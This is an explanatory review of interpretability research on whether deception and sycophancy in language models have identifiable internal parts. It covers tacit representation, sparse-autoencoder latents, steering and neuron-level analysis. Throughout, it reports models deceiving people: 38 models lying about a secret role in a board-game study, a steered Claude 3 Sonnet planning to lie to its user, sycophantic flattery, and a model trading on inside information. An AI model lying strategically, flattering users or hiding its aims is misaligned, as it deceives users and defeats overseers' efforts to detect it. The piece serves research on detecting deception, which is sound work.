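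Unusual examples would help to separate traits that normally occur together. For the toxic persona, researchers could compare a courteous fraudster with a cruel but honest critic. If the latent combines malicious speech with a willingness to break rules, each character should partially activate it, and separate directions for the two traits should steer the model in different ways. If the latent represents a villain as a single whole, researchers should find either no such directions or directions that don't influence the latent.

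## The view that no identifiable part carries the concept

Searching for a deception direction, or for its parts, assumes that deception corresponds to something identifiable in the model. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith consider the possibility that it doesn't. They distinguish the intentional level of description, which concerns a system's beliefs, desires and aims, from the algorithmic level, which concerns how its computation works. Saying that a model wants a buyer to think a car is sound describes it at the intentional level. In the convenient case, one variable in the computation matches one intentional state, as the refusal direction seems to match a decision to refuse. In the least convenient case, it is correct to say that the model deceives people, but the deception is tacit, meaning that it is a product of the computation as a whole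 and no variable or manageable set of variables corresponds to it.

Angelou and Smith claim only that nobody has ruled out the possibility that deception is tacit. They admit that they don't know what researchers should do next if it is.

### The chess program that brought its queen out early

The idea of tacit representation comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He once heard a programmer say that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But the program contained no statement about when to move the queen, and the habit was a side effect of rules about other things.

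A preference for a particular move can be tacit too. Suppose a program chooses between moves A and B by playing out millions of continuations and scoring the positions they lead to. Before the search, nothing in the program records that A is better. After the search, it may hold a score of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but the reasons for those scores lie in millions of positions that the program has already discarded. Similarly, a researcher might be able to read a language model's decision to mislead someone from a single direction and still find no place where the model stores its reasons.

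Dennett also argued that some knowledge has to be tacit. A player can look up the rule for how a knight moves, but must then know how to apply it. If applying each rule required looking up another, the process would never end. This is a good argument, but it doesn't establish which knowledge is tacit, and knowledge of deception could be either tacit or explicit.

In *Inexplicit Information*, Cummins (1986) points out that the programmer's remark would fit several quite different programs. The second column below describes what each might look like in a sycophantic language model.

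| Why the queen comes out early | Possible counterpart in sycophancy |
|---|---|
| The program forms the goal of moving its queen during the game, though nobody wrote that goal into it | The model forms an aim of pleasing the user during the conversation |
| It considers weaker pieces first and rejects their moves as too timid, so it soon reaches the queen | The model rejects blunt replies as impolite, and mostly agreeable ones remain |
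| Good opponents play in a way that draws the queen out | The model treats whatever users tell it as evidence, and some users are confidently wrong |
| It follows an instruction to move the queen early, but has no belief that it should | Training has made agreement a reflex |

The first case isn't tacit, because someone who watched the program's memory during a game would find the goal, even though someone who read only its code would miss it. The third case is the hardest for interpretability because the cause lies partly in the users. Researchers looking for a sycophancy mechanism inside the model would find only a general tendency to believe people.

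### Reading the plans of a chess network

Look-ahead in chess seems likely to be a computation that nobody could interpret. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on Leela Chess Zero, an engine that combines a neural network with a search program. They studied the network without the search, so that it chose a move after processing the board once. The network is a transformer that treats each square much as a language model treats a token.

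The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not, to exclude positions that a simple rule of thumb could solve. A probe on the network's activations could identify, with 92 per cent accuracy, the move the player should make after the opponent's reply. The network also used this information. When the researchers replaced the activation on that later move's destination square with one from a slightly altered board, the network's preference for the correct first move fell, on average by enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play.

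A process resembling search had therefore left readable traces. This doesn't refute Dennett, since the probe can show which moves the network is considering but not why they are good. The full engine, which runs the network many times during a search, may also have preferences that no single run contains. But the experiment shows that a computation that looks ahead can still be readable.

A later study of Leela comes closer to the case of the queen. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network found the right move in its intermediate layers and then chose a different one. Its look-ahead worked normally, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe play. Steering the network against this preference recovered 71.7 per cent of the lost solutions. "It plays too safe" is the same sort of remark as the one Dennett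 heard, and researchers could trace much of the fault to one place, since in 63.4 per cent of the puzzles the right move survived until the last step of the final layer. Successful steering doesn't prove that the network has a separate part for caution, but the fault is more localised than we would expect if the preference belonged only to the network as a whole.

### The visitor who asked where the university was

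Angelou and Smith also suggest that looking for deception inside a network might be a category mistake, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *Descartes' myth* (1949), Ryle describes a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the university is. The visitor expects another building, but the university is the way everything he has seen is organised. A researcher who identified every mechanism involved in a lie and then asked which one was the deception might be making the same mistake.

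This example is a good argument against insisting on a single direction for deception, but not against deception having parts, because the colleges and libraries the visitor has seen are parts of the university. If deception is like the university, the first of the four answers could be right. The model would represent the listener's beliefs and its own aim, and deception would consist in how it combines them.

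Another of Ryle's examples suits the tacit view better. A foreigner watching cricket sees who bowls, bats and keeps wicket, and asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. Team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do the jobs they already have, rather than a further job. Sycophancy might likewise be a way in which the model summarises, advises and corrects, rather than a separate operation.

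Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a system can be sycophantic without using the concept of sycophancy, or even having it, just as a person can be a flatterer without ever thinking about flattery. He considers sycophancy more like a character trait than a concept. Other researchers had found a sycophancy feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, but Chalmers says that the feature alone doesn't establish that the model has the explicit goal of being sycophantic, though it might.

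Strategic deception is less likely to be only a manner of computation. It has to adapt to what the listener believes, so the model must have at least some information about those beliefs while it computes. Angelou and Smith contrast it with simple sycophancy, which they think lacks this flexibility.

Ryle's argument is also limited to how we use words, so we can't use it to predict what we would find by measuring. Team spirit is not another job on the field, but if keen players had faster heartbeats, a doctor could detect keenness with a monitor. Similarly, a direction in a language model's activations could track its manner of answering.

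### Gliders in the Game of Life

Another reason to doubt that deception has identifiable parts is that some systems have no description much shorter than the systems themselves. The way to find out what they will do is generally to run them. Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility, and Angelou and Smith illustrate it with the Game of Life.

Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each of which is alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. A pattern of five live cells, called a glider, reappears after four steps in the same shape, one cell further along a diagonal. The pattern moves across the grid even though the cells stay in place and the rules don't define gliders or movement.

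Gliders show how a stable behaviour can emerge from rules that don't refer to it, but they can also be usefully described at a higher level. Someone who recognises a glider can predict that after 400 steps it will be 100 cells further along, provided nothing is in its way, without calculating each cell. Angelou and Smith accept that irreducibility at one level doesn't rule out simple regularities at another.

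A glider in Conway's Game of Life can be detected even though no fixed set of cells carries it. A detector that checked only five fixed cells would soon lose the glider, but one that searched the whole grid for the pattern would find it. If deception were like a glider, a probe at one layer and along one direction might miss it, but a more flexible detector might find it.

Chalmers gives a more general defence of higher-level descriptions. Even if the details of the computation were enough to predict everything a model did, they might be too complicated for people to understand. We would not learn the model's reasons from them, and we could miss what different cases have in common. A description such as "it is trying to make the buyer think that the car is sound" could therefore be useful even if nothing in the network corresponded neatly to it.

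### Whether a huge model can have a short explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, base a similar doubt on the size of models. A person can keep in mind an explanation about a paragraph long, which takes up less than a kilobyte. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, over a billion times as much. If the paragraph captured what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. They expect a short explanation to leave out the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer and where safety failures often occur.

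This argument is convincing for a complete explanation of a model, but weaker for a single concept. Most of those terabytes are needed for languages, facts and skills that have little to do with deception, so a short account of deception wouldn't imply that the whole model could be small. For example, the mechanism Prakash and colleagues found for tracking characters' beliefs can be described in four steps, although the model has 70 billion parameters.

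The point about edge cases is harder to answer, because that mechanism was tested mostly on very short stories with the same template. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2023 study of another 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying components involved in one task, but those components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. An explanation of deception that covered only textbook lies would have the same weakness.

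Hendrycks and Hiscott reject explaining models through small components. They recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead, and say they have used such patterns to make models more honest. Their position is still compatible with a single direction representing honesty or deception.

### The dispute over "category mistake"

A reader commenting on Angelou and Smith's blog post objected that "category mistake" was too strong, because some intentional states, most obviously refusal, do have readable counterparts. The reader also cited *Interpretability of LLM Deception*, which induced 20 language models with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters to lie knowingly, and described three stages of deception in their activations. The reader added that even a very complicated state must have some implementation, which at worst would be the entire network, and that learning it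 was only half the network would be progress.

Angelou and Smith replied that they expected some states to have simple counterparts, but said a few successes don't show that every state relevant to safety has one. They added that even if every such state did, researchers might not find the counterparts before models became capable of dangerous deception. Smith conceded that he should perhaps give more weight to the possibility that deception is one of the simple cases. He also allowed that training a probe on examples of a particular bad behaviour might not require solving the general problem.

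The critic then proposed an easier target. If models store their beliefs in a readable form, a detector could flag any statement that contradicts a stored belief. The critic suggested that this would catch all intentional lies, and therefore all strategic deception. Smith doubted that models store all their beliefs this way. A model may well store the fact that Paris is in France, but it might have to work out on the spot whether a safeguard is adequate. He also pointed out that the detector would miss bullshitting.

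The critic is right that nothing yet shows that searching for identifiable parts is a category mistake. But the reply matters more to a developer who wants to rule out deception, because a single tacit form of deception would invalidate a guarantee based on reading the other forms.

### Removing deception and watching it return

Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to test the view by experiment. The model was DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters, and the definition of deception was giving a false answer when the prompt calls for one. GPT-4 wrote 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements. Kapelko trained sparse autoencoders on the model's activations in two of its layers and then repeated a cycle ten times:

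1. Give each latent a "deception score": its highest activation on the false statements divided by its average activation on the true ones.
2. Remove the latents with the highest scores, up to 50 at a time.
3. Train the model for five rounds on the false statements alone.
4. Measure the score again, along with the model's perplexity, which is higher when the model is worse at predicting ordinary text.

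The score dropped sharply after each removal and recovered during retraining, often above its earlier level. It showed no lasting decline over the ten cycles, while perplexity rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that the model found new ways to deceive, and that deception is distributed through the network and entangled with its general language ability.

The evidence for this view is weak. After every removal, the model was trained further in exactly what the removal was meant to stop, so one would expect almost any ability to recover. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, found the same recovery for place names, a very simple concept. They removed the half of a model's neurons most closely associated with place names and scored from 0 to 1 how well it could label names in text. In DistilBERT, a model of similar size to Kapelko's, the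 score fell from 0.94 to 0.03 and was back at 0.92 after two rounds of retraining. Because even a concept this simple can recover, recovery can't show that a concept has no identifiable parts.

The deception score measures activations, not how often the model says something false. It also compares a maximum with an average. A latent might reach 10 on one statement in a hundred, whether true or false, and stay at zero on the rest. Its maximum would be 10 and its average 0.1, so it would score 100 despite having nothing to do with falsehood. A latent that is always at 2 on false statements and at 1 on true ones would detect falsehood perfectly but score only 2. Kapelko may therefore have removed many latents unrelated to deception.

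The rise in perplexity is also ambiguous, because it happened mainly during the retraining, and 50 rounds of training on falsehoods might harm a small model even with all its latents intact. Kapelko acknowledges that the study needs to compare these results with the effect of removing random latents. The model also had no listener to mislead and nothing to gain from doing so. We can learn very little about strategic deception in a modern chatbot from an 82-million-parameter model that produces false sentences on request.

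### What would count for and against the view

A failed search for the part that carries a concept is weak evidence that no such part exists. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and a search that relies on mislabelled examples could miss a real part. The tools can also be at fault. *The Secret Agenda* (2025), a study of strategic lying in 38 models, reports that latents automatically labelled as related to deception failed tests of both activation and steering. Unlabelled activations, taken together, still helped to detect whether a model was complying, so they contained useful information that the labels had missed.

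A success would count against the view much more clearly. If researchers ran the experiment with the faulty car and found that changing the model's representation of the buyer's beliefs stopped its denials, that kind of deception would have at least one identifiable part. Other kinds could still be tacit, but each such result would leave fewer kinds to which the view could apply.

To support the view, researchers would need more than another failed search for a part that carries deception. They could first plant a known mechanism for a comparable behaviour in a model and check that their tools find it. If the same tools then found nothing for deception in that model, the failure would be stronger evidence. If deception belongs to the network as a whole, it should also weaken gradually as researchers remove more components, and the choice of components should matter little. If the network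 instead has several copies of a part, deception should survive the first few removals but collapse once the last copy is gone.

Angelou and Smith suggest a fallback in case deception turns out to be tacit. The abilities it draws on, such as modelling the user, occur far more often than deception itself, so researchers could collect enough examples to train a classifier for each ability, even without understanding how the model implements it.

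## Whether sparse features supply the parts

To train a separate classifier for each ability that deception draws on, researchers must first list those abilities, and they may miss parts that the model uses. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require a list because it learns a dictionary of directions from the model's activations alone. Researchers then search the dictionary's entries, called latents, for ones that seem to concern deception or sycophancy. These latents are the best-known candidates for the parts of an abstract concept.

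### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder turns an activation into a list of scores, one for each latent, and the decoder uses the scores to rebuild the activation. For an activation x, the standard version computes:

- **Score of latent i:** fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)
- **Rebuilt activation:** x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c
- **Loss:** ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

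To score each latent, the encoder measures how well x matches the latent's pattern eᵢ, adds an offset bᵢ, and replaces a negative result with zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ, which has length 1, by its score and adds the results to a fixed list c. The loss, which training is designed to reduce, is the squared error of the copy plus λ times a penalty on the scores. The researchers choose λ.

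Suppose a dictionary has four latents, with the directions A = (0.6, 0.8, 0), B = (0, 0, 1), C = (0.8, −0.6, 0) and D = (0, 1, 0). The encoder uses the same four directions, each offset is −1, and c is zero. The activation (2, 1, 5) has dot products of 2, 5, 1 and 1 with these directions, so adding the offsets gives scores of 1, 4, 0 and 0. The decoder returns 1 × A + 4 × B = (0.6, 0.8, 4). The squared error is 1.4² + 0.2² + 1² = 3, and with λ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.5, for a loss of 3.5. A lower λ would allow a closer copy of the activation but leave more latents active.

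Real dictionaries are far larger. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes one with about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The paper's dictionaries captured at least 65 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. The rest could contain part of the mechanism behind a lie, which a search through the latents would miss.

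Training doesn't name the latents, so researchers label each one by reading the passages on which it scores highest, or by asking a language model to summarise what those passages have in common. The label therefore describes the passages, not what the network does with the latent. Templeton and colleagues checked four simple latents and found that passages with high scores almost always fitted the label. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a latent responds when its subject is present. A developer who wants to catch lies needs that reliability more than an assurance that high-scoring passages fit the label.

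### Why a latent may not be a basic part

Autoencoders of different sizes can describe the same activations at different levels of detail. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, a small dictionary has six latents, for three colours and three shapes, while a larger one may have nine, one for each combination. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the penalty on the sum of the scores. If "red" and "circle" are perpendicular directions of length 1, the smaller dictionary describes a red circle with two scores of 1, which add up to 2. A "red circle" latent points halfway between them and needs a single score of √2, or about 1.41. Both descriptions reproduce the activation perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty, so training favours the nine combinations even though the network uses six features.

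The same thing could happen with deception. Suppose a model has one direction for deception and others for exams, business and marriage. A large dictionary might contain the latents "deception in exams", "deception in business" and "deception in marriage", but none for deception in general. Someone who read only the labels would conclude that the model has three separate kinds of deception, even though it uses the same deception direction in all three. The cosine similarities between the latents could hint at this shared direction. If the underlying directions are perpendicular and equal in length, any two of these latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5, whereas latents with nothing in common would be close to 0.

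In feature splitting, several narrow latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. One team found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, and a larger dictionary had separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text instead. These narrower latents represent kinds of base64 rather than parts of it, since any one of them is enough for the text to be base64. Splitting does not show what a network uses to recognise base64.

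Feature absorption is a worse problem for anyone who wants to monitor a model. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a remedy, describes it as leaving "holes" in a general latent where a more specific one has taken over. A latent for deception might respond to fraud, adultery and espionage but not to cheating in exams, because an exam latent covers those cases. The penalty also encourages absorption, because the general feature is present whenever the specific one is, and using one latent for both incurs a smaller penalty than using two. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives a proof that absorption lowers the penalty and leaves the copy unchanged.

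Researchers measure absorption with a task that has clear answers, naming the first letter of a word. They train a probe to find the direction for a letter, pick the latents that best detect that letter, and count the words on which those latents fail (*Tree SAE*, 2026). According to the survey, average failure rates reached about 35 per cent and rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. The survey notes, however, that these rates compare latents with probes. The model itself may not have a general feature for each letter, in which case the error could lie in the probe rather than the dictionary.

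### Taking the latents apart

Leask and colleagues asked whether a dictionary could supply a complete list of basic units. They moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using a small language model, GPT-2, and a larger one, Gemma 2. Some latents improved the smaller dictionary's copy of the activations, which showed that they carried information it lacked. Others made the copy worse because they duplicated something already there. For example, a dictionary with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in a dictionary half the size. Failing to find a part of deception in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

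The researchers then trained a second autoencoder on the latents' directions instead of on activations. It described each of the 49,152 latents using about four of its 2,304 entries. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into entries for science, fame, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with E, and the latent for Android, the phone software, into entries for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given the labels of a latent's entries, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

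This shows that a latent need not be indivisible, but the pieces are not clearly parts in the sense that wheels are parts of a car. They pass the independence test fairly well, since similar directions turned up in small dictionaries trained directly on activations. They do less well on prediction. The components recovered only 55 per cent of the variation in the latents' directions, and "famous German scientist" describes Max Planck as well as Einstein. Some of the pieces also look more like associations than ingredients. Californian cities presumably appear under Android because Google is in one, but nobody needs the idea of a Californian city to understand what Android is. A deception latent might similarly split into politics, adultery and banking, which would be topics where the training text discusses deception rather than parts of the concept.

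The forum post *Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features* uses a simpler test, which gives a sense of how often labels mislead. It took latents at random from Gemma 2 and had ChatGPT suggest five components for each one, then write three sentences per component that should activate the latent. About 35 per cent of the latents activated on sentences for all five components. Others were narrower than their labels. For example, one labelled as Danish history and politics activated mostly on the German occupation. About a third never activated, but many of these probably track specific characters, such as curly brackets, which the sentences described but did not contain.

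### The deception and flattery latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known latents for deception and sycophancy come from Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in March 2024. Templeton and colleagues found them by training three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model. Earlier successes had involved much smaller models, so finding latents for abstract subjects in a commercial model was a landmark. The company has since scaled back the research programme behind this work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to understand models fully by breaking them into components, and now puts more weight on research that could help with safety within 18 months.

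The team usually found a latent by writing a prompt about the subject and checking which latents scored highest. They tested it by fixing its score at a multiple of the highest value they had observed and reading the model's replies. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy, instead steers along the latent's direction in the usual way.

| Latent | Texts that activated it | Effect of turning it up |
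|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic praise | Flattery of emperors and masters | At five times the maximum, lavish praise for a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses" |
| Secrecy or discreetness | Covert operations, anonymous donations, secret court orders | At five times the maximum, a plan to lie to the user, written out in the model's notes |
| Internal conflict | People torn between two choices | At twice the maximum, an admission that the model had not forgotten a word |

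The last row comes from a small case study of a false statement. When a user asked Claude to forget a word, it normally claimed to have forgotten it, which this kind of network can't do. Turning up the internal-conflict latent made it repeat the word and explain that it couldn't forget. Turning up a different latent, for openness and honesty, also made it answer truthfully. Being torn between two choices isn't part of deception on any definition, since many liars feel no conflict, so a latent can change a behaviour without being one of its parts.

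The team listed two more latents related to sycophancy, one for sarcastic praise and one for remarks like "I'm an orphan too", in which a speaker claims to share someone's experience. These two and the latent for sycophantic praise seem to represent different things a flatterer, or someone mocking a flatterer, might say. If they belong to sycophancy at all, they are kinds of it rather than parts. They may be even narrower, because the passages for sycophantic praise are full of phrases like "great and powerful one", and a chatbot that overrates a user's business plan rarely talks that way. Turning up the sycophantic praise latent made Claude gush, but that doesn't show whether the latent is involved in Claude's ordinary flattery.

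The secrecy latent is a better candidate for a part. It responds to anonymous donors as well as covert operations, so it is not confined to dishonest conduct, and turning it up to five times its maximum led the model to plan a lie. This is some evidence that the latent is independent and reusable. But that setting is far outside the model's normal range, so the result doesn't show that Claude's usual lies depend on secrecy. Testing that would require collecting lies the model tells unprompted, setting the latent to zero, and counting how many remain.

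Other latents concerned manipulation, treacherous turns, and biding one's time while hiding one's strength. Templeton and colleagues warn against reading much into the existence of these latents. They distinguish knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying, and any model trained on enough novels will learn about lies.

Another result from the same study suggests that the search method can miss latents that affect the model's answer. The researchers gave Claude a sentence to complete about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The latents for the Los Angeles Lakers and for California both affected the answer, but they ranked only 70th and 97th by score. Only three of the ten highest-scoring latents were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. The researchers acknowledge choosing a convenient example. Still, someone who inspects the most active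 latents during a lie may learn more about the conversation than about the lie.

### Breaking a sycophancy direction into latents

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) shows that using an autoencoder to rewrite a steering direction as a sum of latents can go badly wrong. The study tested directions that steer a model towards seven behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and refusal. The same two latents ranked highest for all seven, and the rest of the top five were much the same. The top five were also much the same for a vector of zeros, which does not represent any behaviour.

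The cause is the encoder's offset. An autoencoder learns from whole activations, and the steering directions had lengths outside the range of activations at that layer, so the offsets largely determined the scores. For example, a latent with an offset of +0.5 scores 0.5 on a list of zeros, whatever it represents. A researcher who tested only the sycophancy direction could easily have given those latents a plausible interpretation.

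The encoder also can't produce negative scores. A sycophancy direction is a difference between two averages, so it may consist partly of things that sycophantic replies contain less of, such as criticism. Representing "less criticism" with a criticism latent would require a negative score.

Comparing the latents' average scores on sycophantic and other replies avoids both difficulties, because the autoencoder processes ordinary activations before the subtraction. Wang and colleagues used this kind of comparison to find the toxic persona. It produces a list of latents that accompany the behaviour, which can mix parts, kinds and typical topics. Suppose all the sycophantic replies in a dataset praise users' poems. Latents for poetry, for compliments and for the user's opinion of the poem might all score higher than usual. The poetry latent reflects only the topic, and its score should return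 to normal when users ask about their tax returns instead. The compliments latent reflects a kind of sycophancy, and should be inactive when the model gives in on a point of fact. The latent for the user's opinion could be a part if it is active in both situations and also when the model politely disagrees.

Many researchers use labels to shorten such lists. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) gives a language model each latent's description and the words that activate it most, then asks whether the latent is related to sycophancy, yes or no. This method is quick, but it favours latents for the topic of flattery. A latent that tracks what the user thinks would probably have a label about opinions or surveys, and the language model might well reject it.

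### Lies that the deception latents did not register

*The Secret Agenda* put labelled latents to a much harder test by examining them while a model was lying. The study adapted a board game in which players secretly belong to parties. Each model received a written record of five rounds and part of a sixth. The model was the hidden leader of the Fascists and would win if the other players elected it president. Two of them were demanding to know its party. The rules forbade lying but nobody enforced them, and the prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win.

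All 38 models lied about their party at least once, but they didn't always lie. Grok 3 lied in two of ten trials, and in a version with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly said it was with the Liars. In a version that replaced the Fascists and Liberals with slugs and snails, all six models that played still lied at least once.

The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with a public dictionary and automatic labels. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Secrecy was also the most promising of the deception latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. But the Gemma latent may have been responding to the rules of the game, which mention secret roles and hidden loyalties throughout.

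The steering experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and the version with slugs and snails. The researchers chose more than 100 latents, with labels such as "tactical deception and misdirection methods", and set them to the lowest and highest values that the software allowed. The model, whose secret role was leader of the slugs, still claimed to be a snail. Lowering a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning them.

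An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once occasionally prevented the lie, but it also made the model barely coherent. Raising a latent labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts it normally answered honestly. The third exception was a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations", which at full strength produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies, although its label doesn't suggest any connection to honesty.

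*The Secret Agenda* concludes that current labels don't identify the mechanisms behind strategic lying. Its evidence supports this but is limited, because it comes from a pilot study. Each model played between 2 and 30 times, and some records were lost when a website closed. The researchers say they ran too few trials to draw statistical conclusions about most of the models. The steering will also be hard to repeat in the same way, because Goodfire has retired its demonstration interface, according to a February 2026 notice on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

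Suppression may have failed because the latents were as inactive in Llama as their counterparts were in Gemma, leaving little to suppress. If so, both negative results show only that the researchers picked the wrong latents, and they leave open whether the right ones exist.

The experiment may have used the wrong latents, because a latent can respond to the topic of deception without responding to the act. A latent gets the label "deception" if it responds to passages about deception, such as a review of a spy novel, but a lie usually doesn't mention deception. "I am a Snail" is the same sentence whether a snail or a slug says it, so a latent that tracks the topic should not respond to it in either case. The banana experiment can't expose this problem because the behavior it tests is talking about bananas, so a latent that tracks the topic also tracks the behavior. A fairer comparison would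 be with an act that has no vocabulary of its own, such as changing the subject. It would be more informative if suitably labeled latents could control that act but not lying.

As with other role-play, it's also debatable whether the models were deceiving anyone. It may be correct for latents that represent betrayal as it appears in novels and news reports to stay inactive when somebody bluffs at a board game.

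The same paper reports a success with unlabelled latents, but in an experiment on insider trading rather than lying. The researchers gave a Llama model 149 prompts inviting it to trade on inside information, and found that the latents' activity separated the cases in which it traded from those in which it refused. The latents that distinguished them best concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, which are roughly the contents of an order to buy shares. This suggests that latents are good at detecting what a text is about.

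Latents whose labels mention deception sometimes do better, as one did when Wang and colleagues tested it in GPT-4o. A label is therefore a reasonable starting point for a search, provided that researchers then test the latent on actual lies.

### Neurons and weights as alternative units

Some researchers now think the field should have kept looking for these parts among the network's own components. Each neuron in a language model's layers computes a number, multiplies a fixed direction by it, and adds the result to the activation. Researchers turned to autoencoders because a single neuron often responds to several apparently unrelated subjects. But neurons have the advantage that the model computes with them, so researchers don't have to choose a dictionary size, as they do with an autoencoder.

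Cammarata estimates that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI put the interpretable share at about 1.7 per cent. He attributes the difference to better tools, newer models, and a process in which a neuron's job spreads to neighbouring cases during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. He acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

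In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Using these descriptions, a judge model distinguished passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Switching off the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations at each step worsened the Qwen model's predictions by only 2.9 per cent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoders do.

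The length of such descriptions depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. An explanation of one lie in terms of neurons could therefore be very long, even if each neuron had a clear function.

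Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) is more directly relevant to the problem with labels because it examines what neurons add to the activation as well as what makes them respond. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron adds the name "John". Its automatic label, based on the inputs, doesn't mention John. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron that helps produce lies might seem just as incoherent if judged by the texts that activate it, and make sense only if judged by its effect on the reply.

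Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons mostly represent related concepts. If deception works the same way, removing any one neuron would do little, and a researcher would have to find the whole group for the removal test to succeed. In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they tested neurons as detectors of harmful text. The neurons did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

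Using neurons doesn't entirely remove the coloured-shapes problem. Cammarata's larger vision models had separate neurons for specific kinds of car, and a large language model could similarly have a neuron for deception in exams. But that neuron would be part of the model itself, whereas a narrow autoencoder feature may be a side effect of the penalty.

A more radical proposal divides up the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it computes one activation from another. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) express each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction to its output. They train the pieces so that as few as possible are necessary for any given input. It must be possible to remove the others in any combination, including the combinations that an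 adversarial search finds most damaging, without changing the output much.

The words "in any combination" make the rule stricter. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a number and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, so a looser rule would treat both as idle. The stricter rule counts both as necessary because removing either one alone would break the computation. Braun and colleagues argue that the stricter rule should also prevent feature splitting, and they found less splitting than in comparable methods based on activations. They also edited the pieces that predict emoticons and changed the model's behaviour as intended.

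A piece of the weights is closer to what "part" means for the car detector, because it is a step in the computation and not just a pattern in the results. The two alternatives to autoencoders may also agree. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, doubts that these neurons store extra features in overlapping form, partly because Braun and colleagues found fewer active pieces than neurons in the layers that contain them. But their model had only four layers and 67 million parameters, which makes it far too small to plan a lie to a car buyer and even smaller than the model from which Kapelko tried to remove deception.

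## Whether sycophancy is one thing, several kinds or a blend of traits

Better units of analysis won't reveal the parts of sycophancy if the word covers several unrelated mechanisms. The word "jade", for example, covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which look alike but differ in chemistry, so a chemist who searched for a structure common to all jade would not find one.

According to the several-kinds view, "sycophancy" is one name for several different things, just as "jade" is one name for two minerals. People call a reply sycophantic because of how it comes across, and different computations could produce the same impression. A chatbot can praise a user's reasoning and still reject the conclusion, or accept a false claim without praising the user. If separate mechanisms produce these replies, a single sycophancy score won't show which of them a model has.

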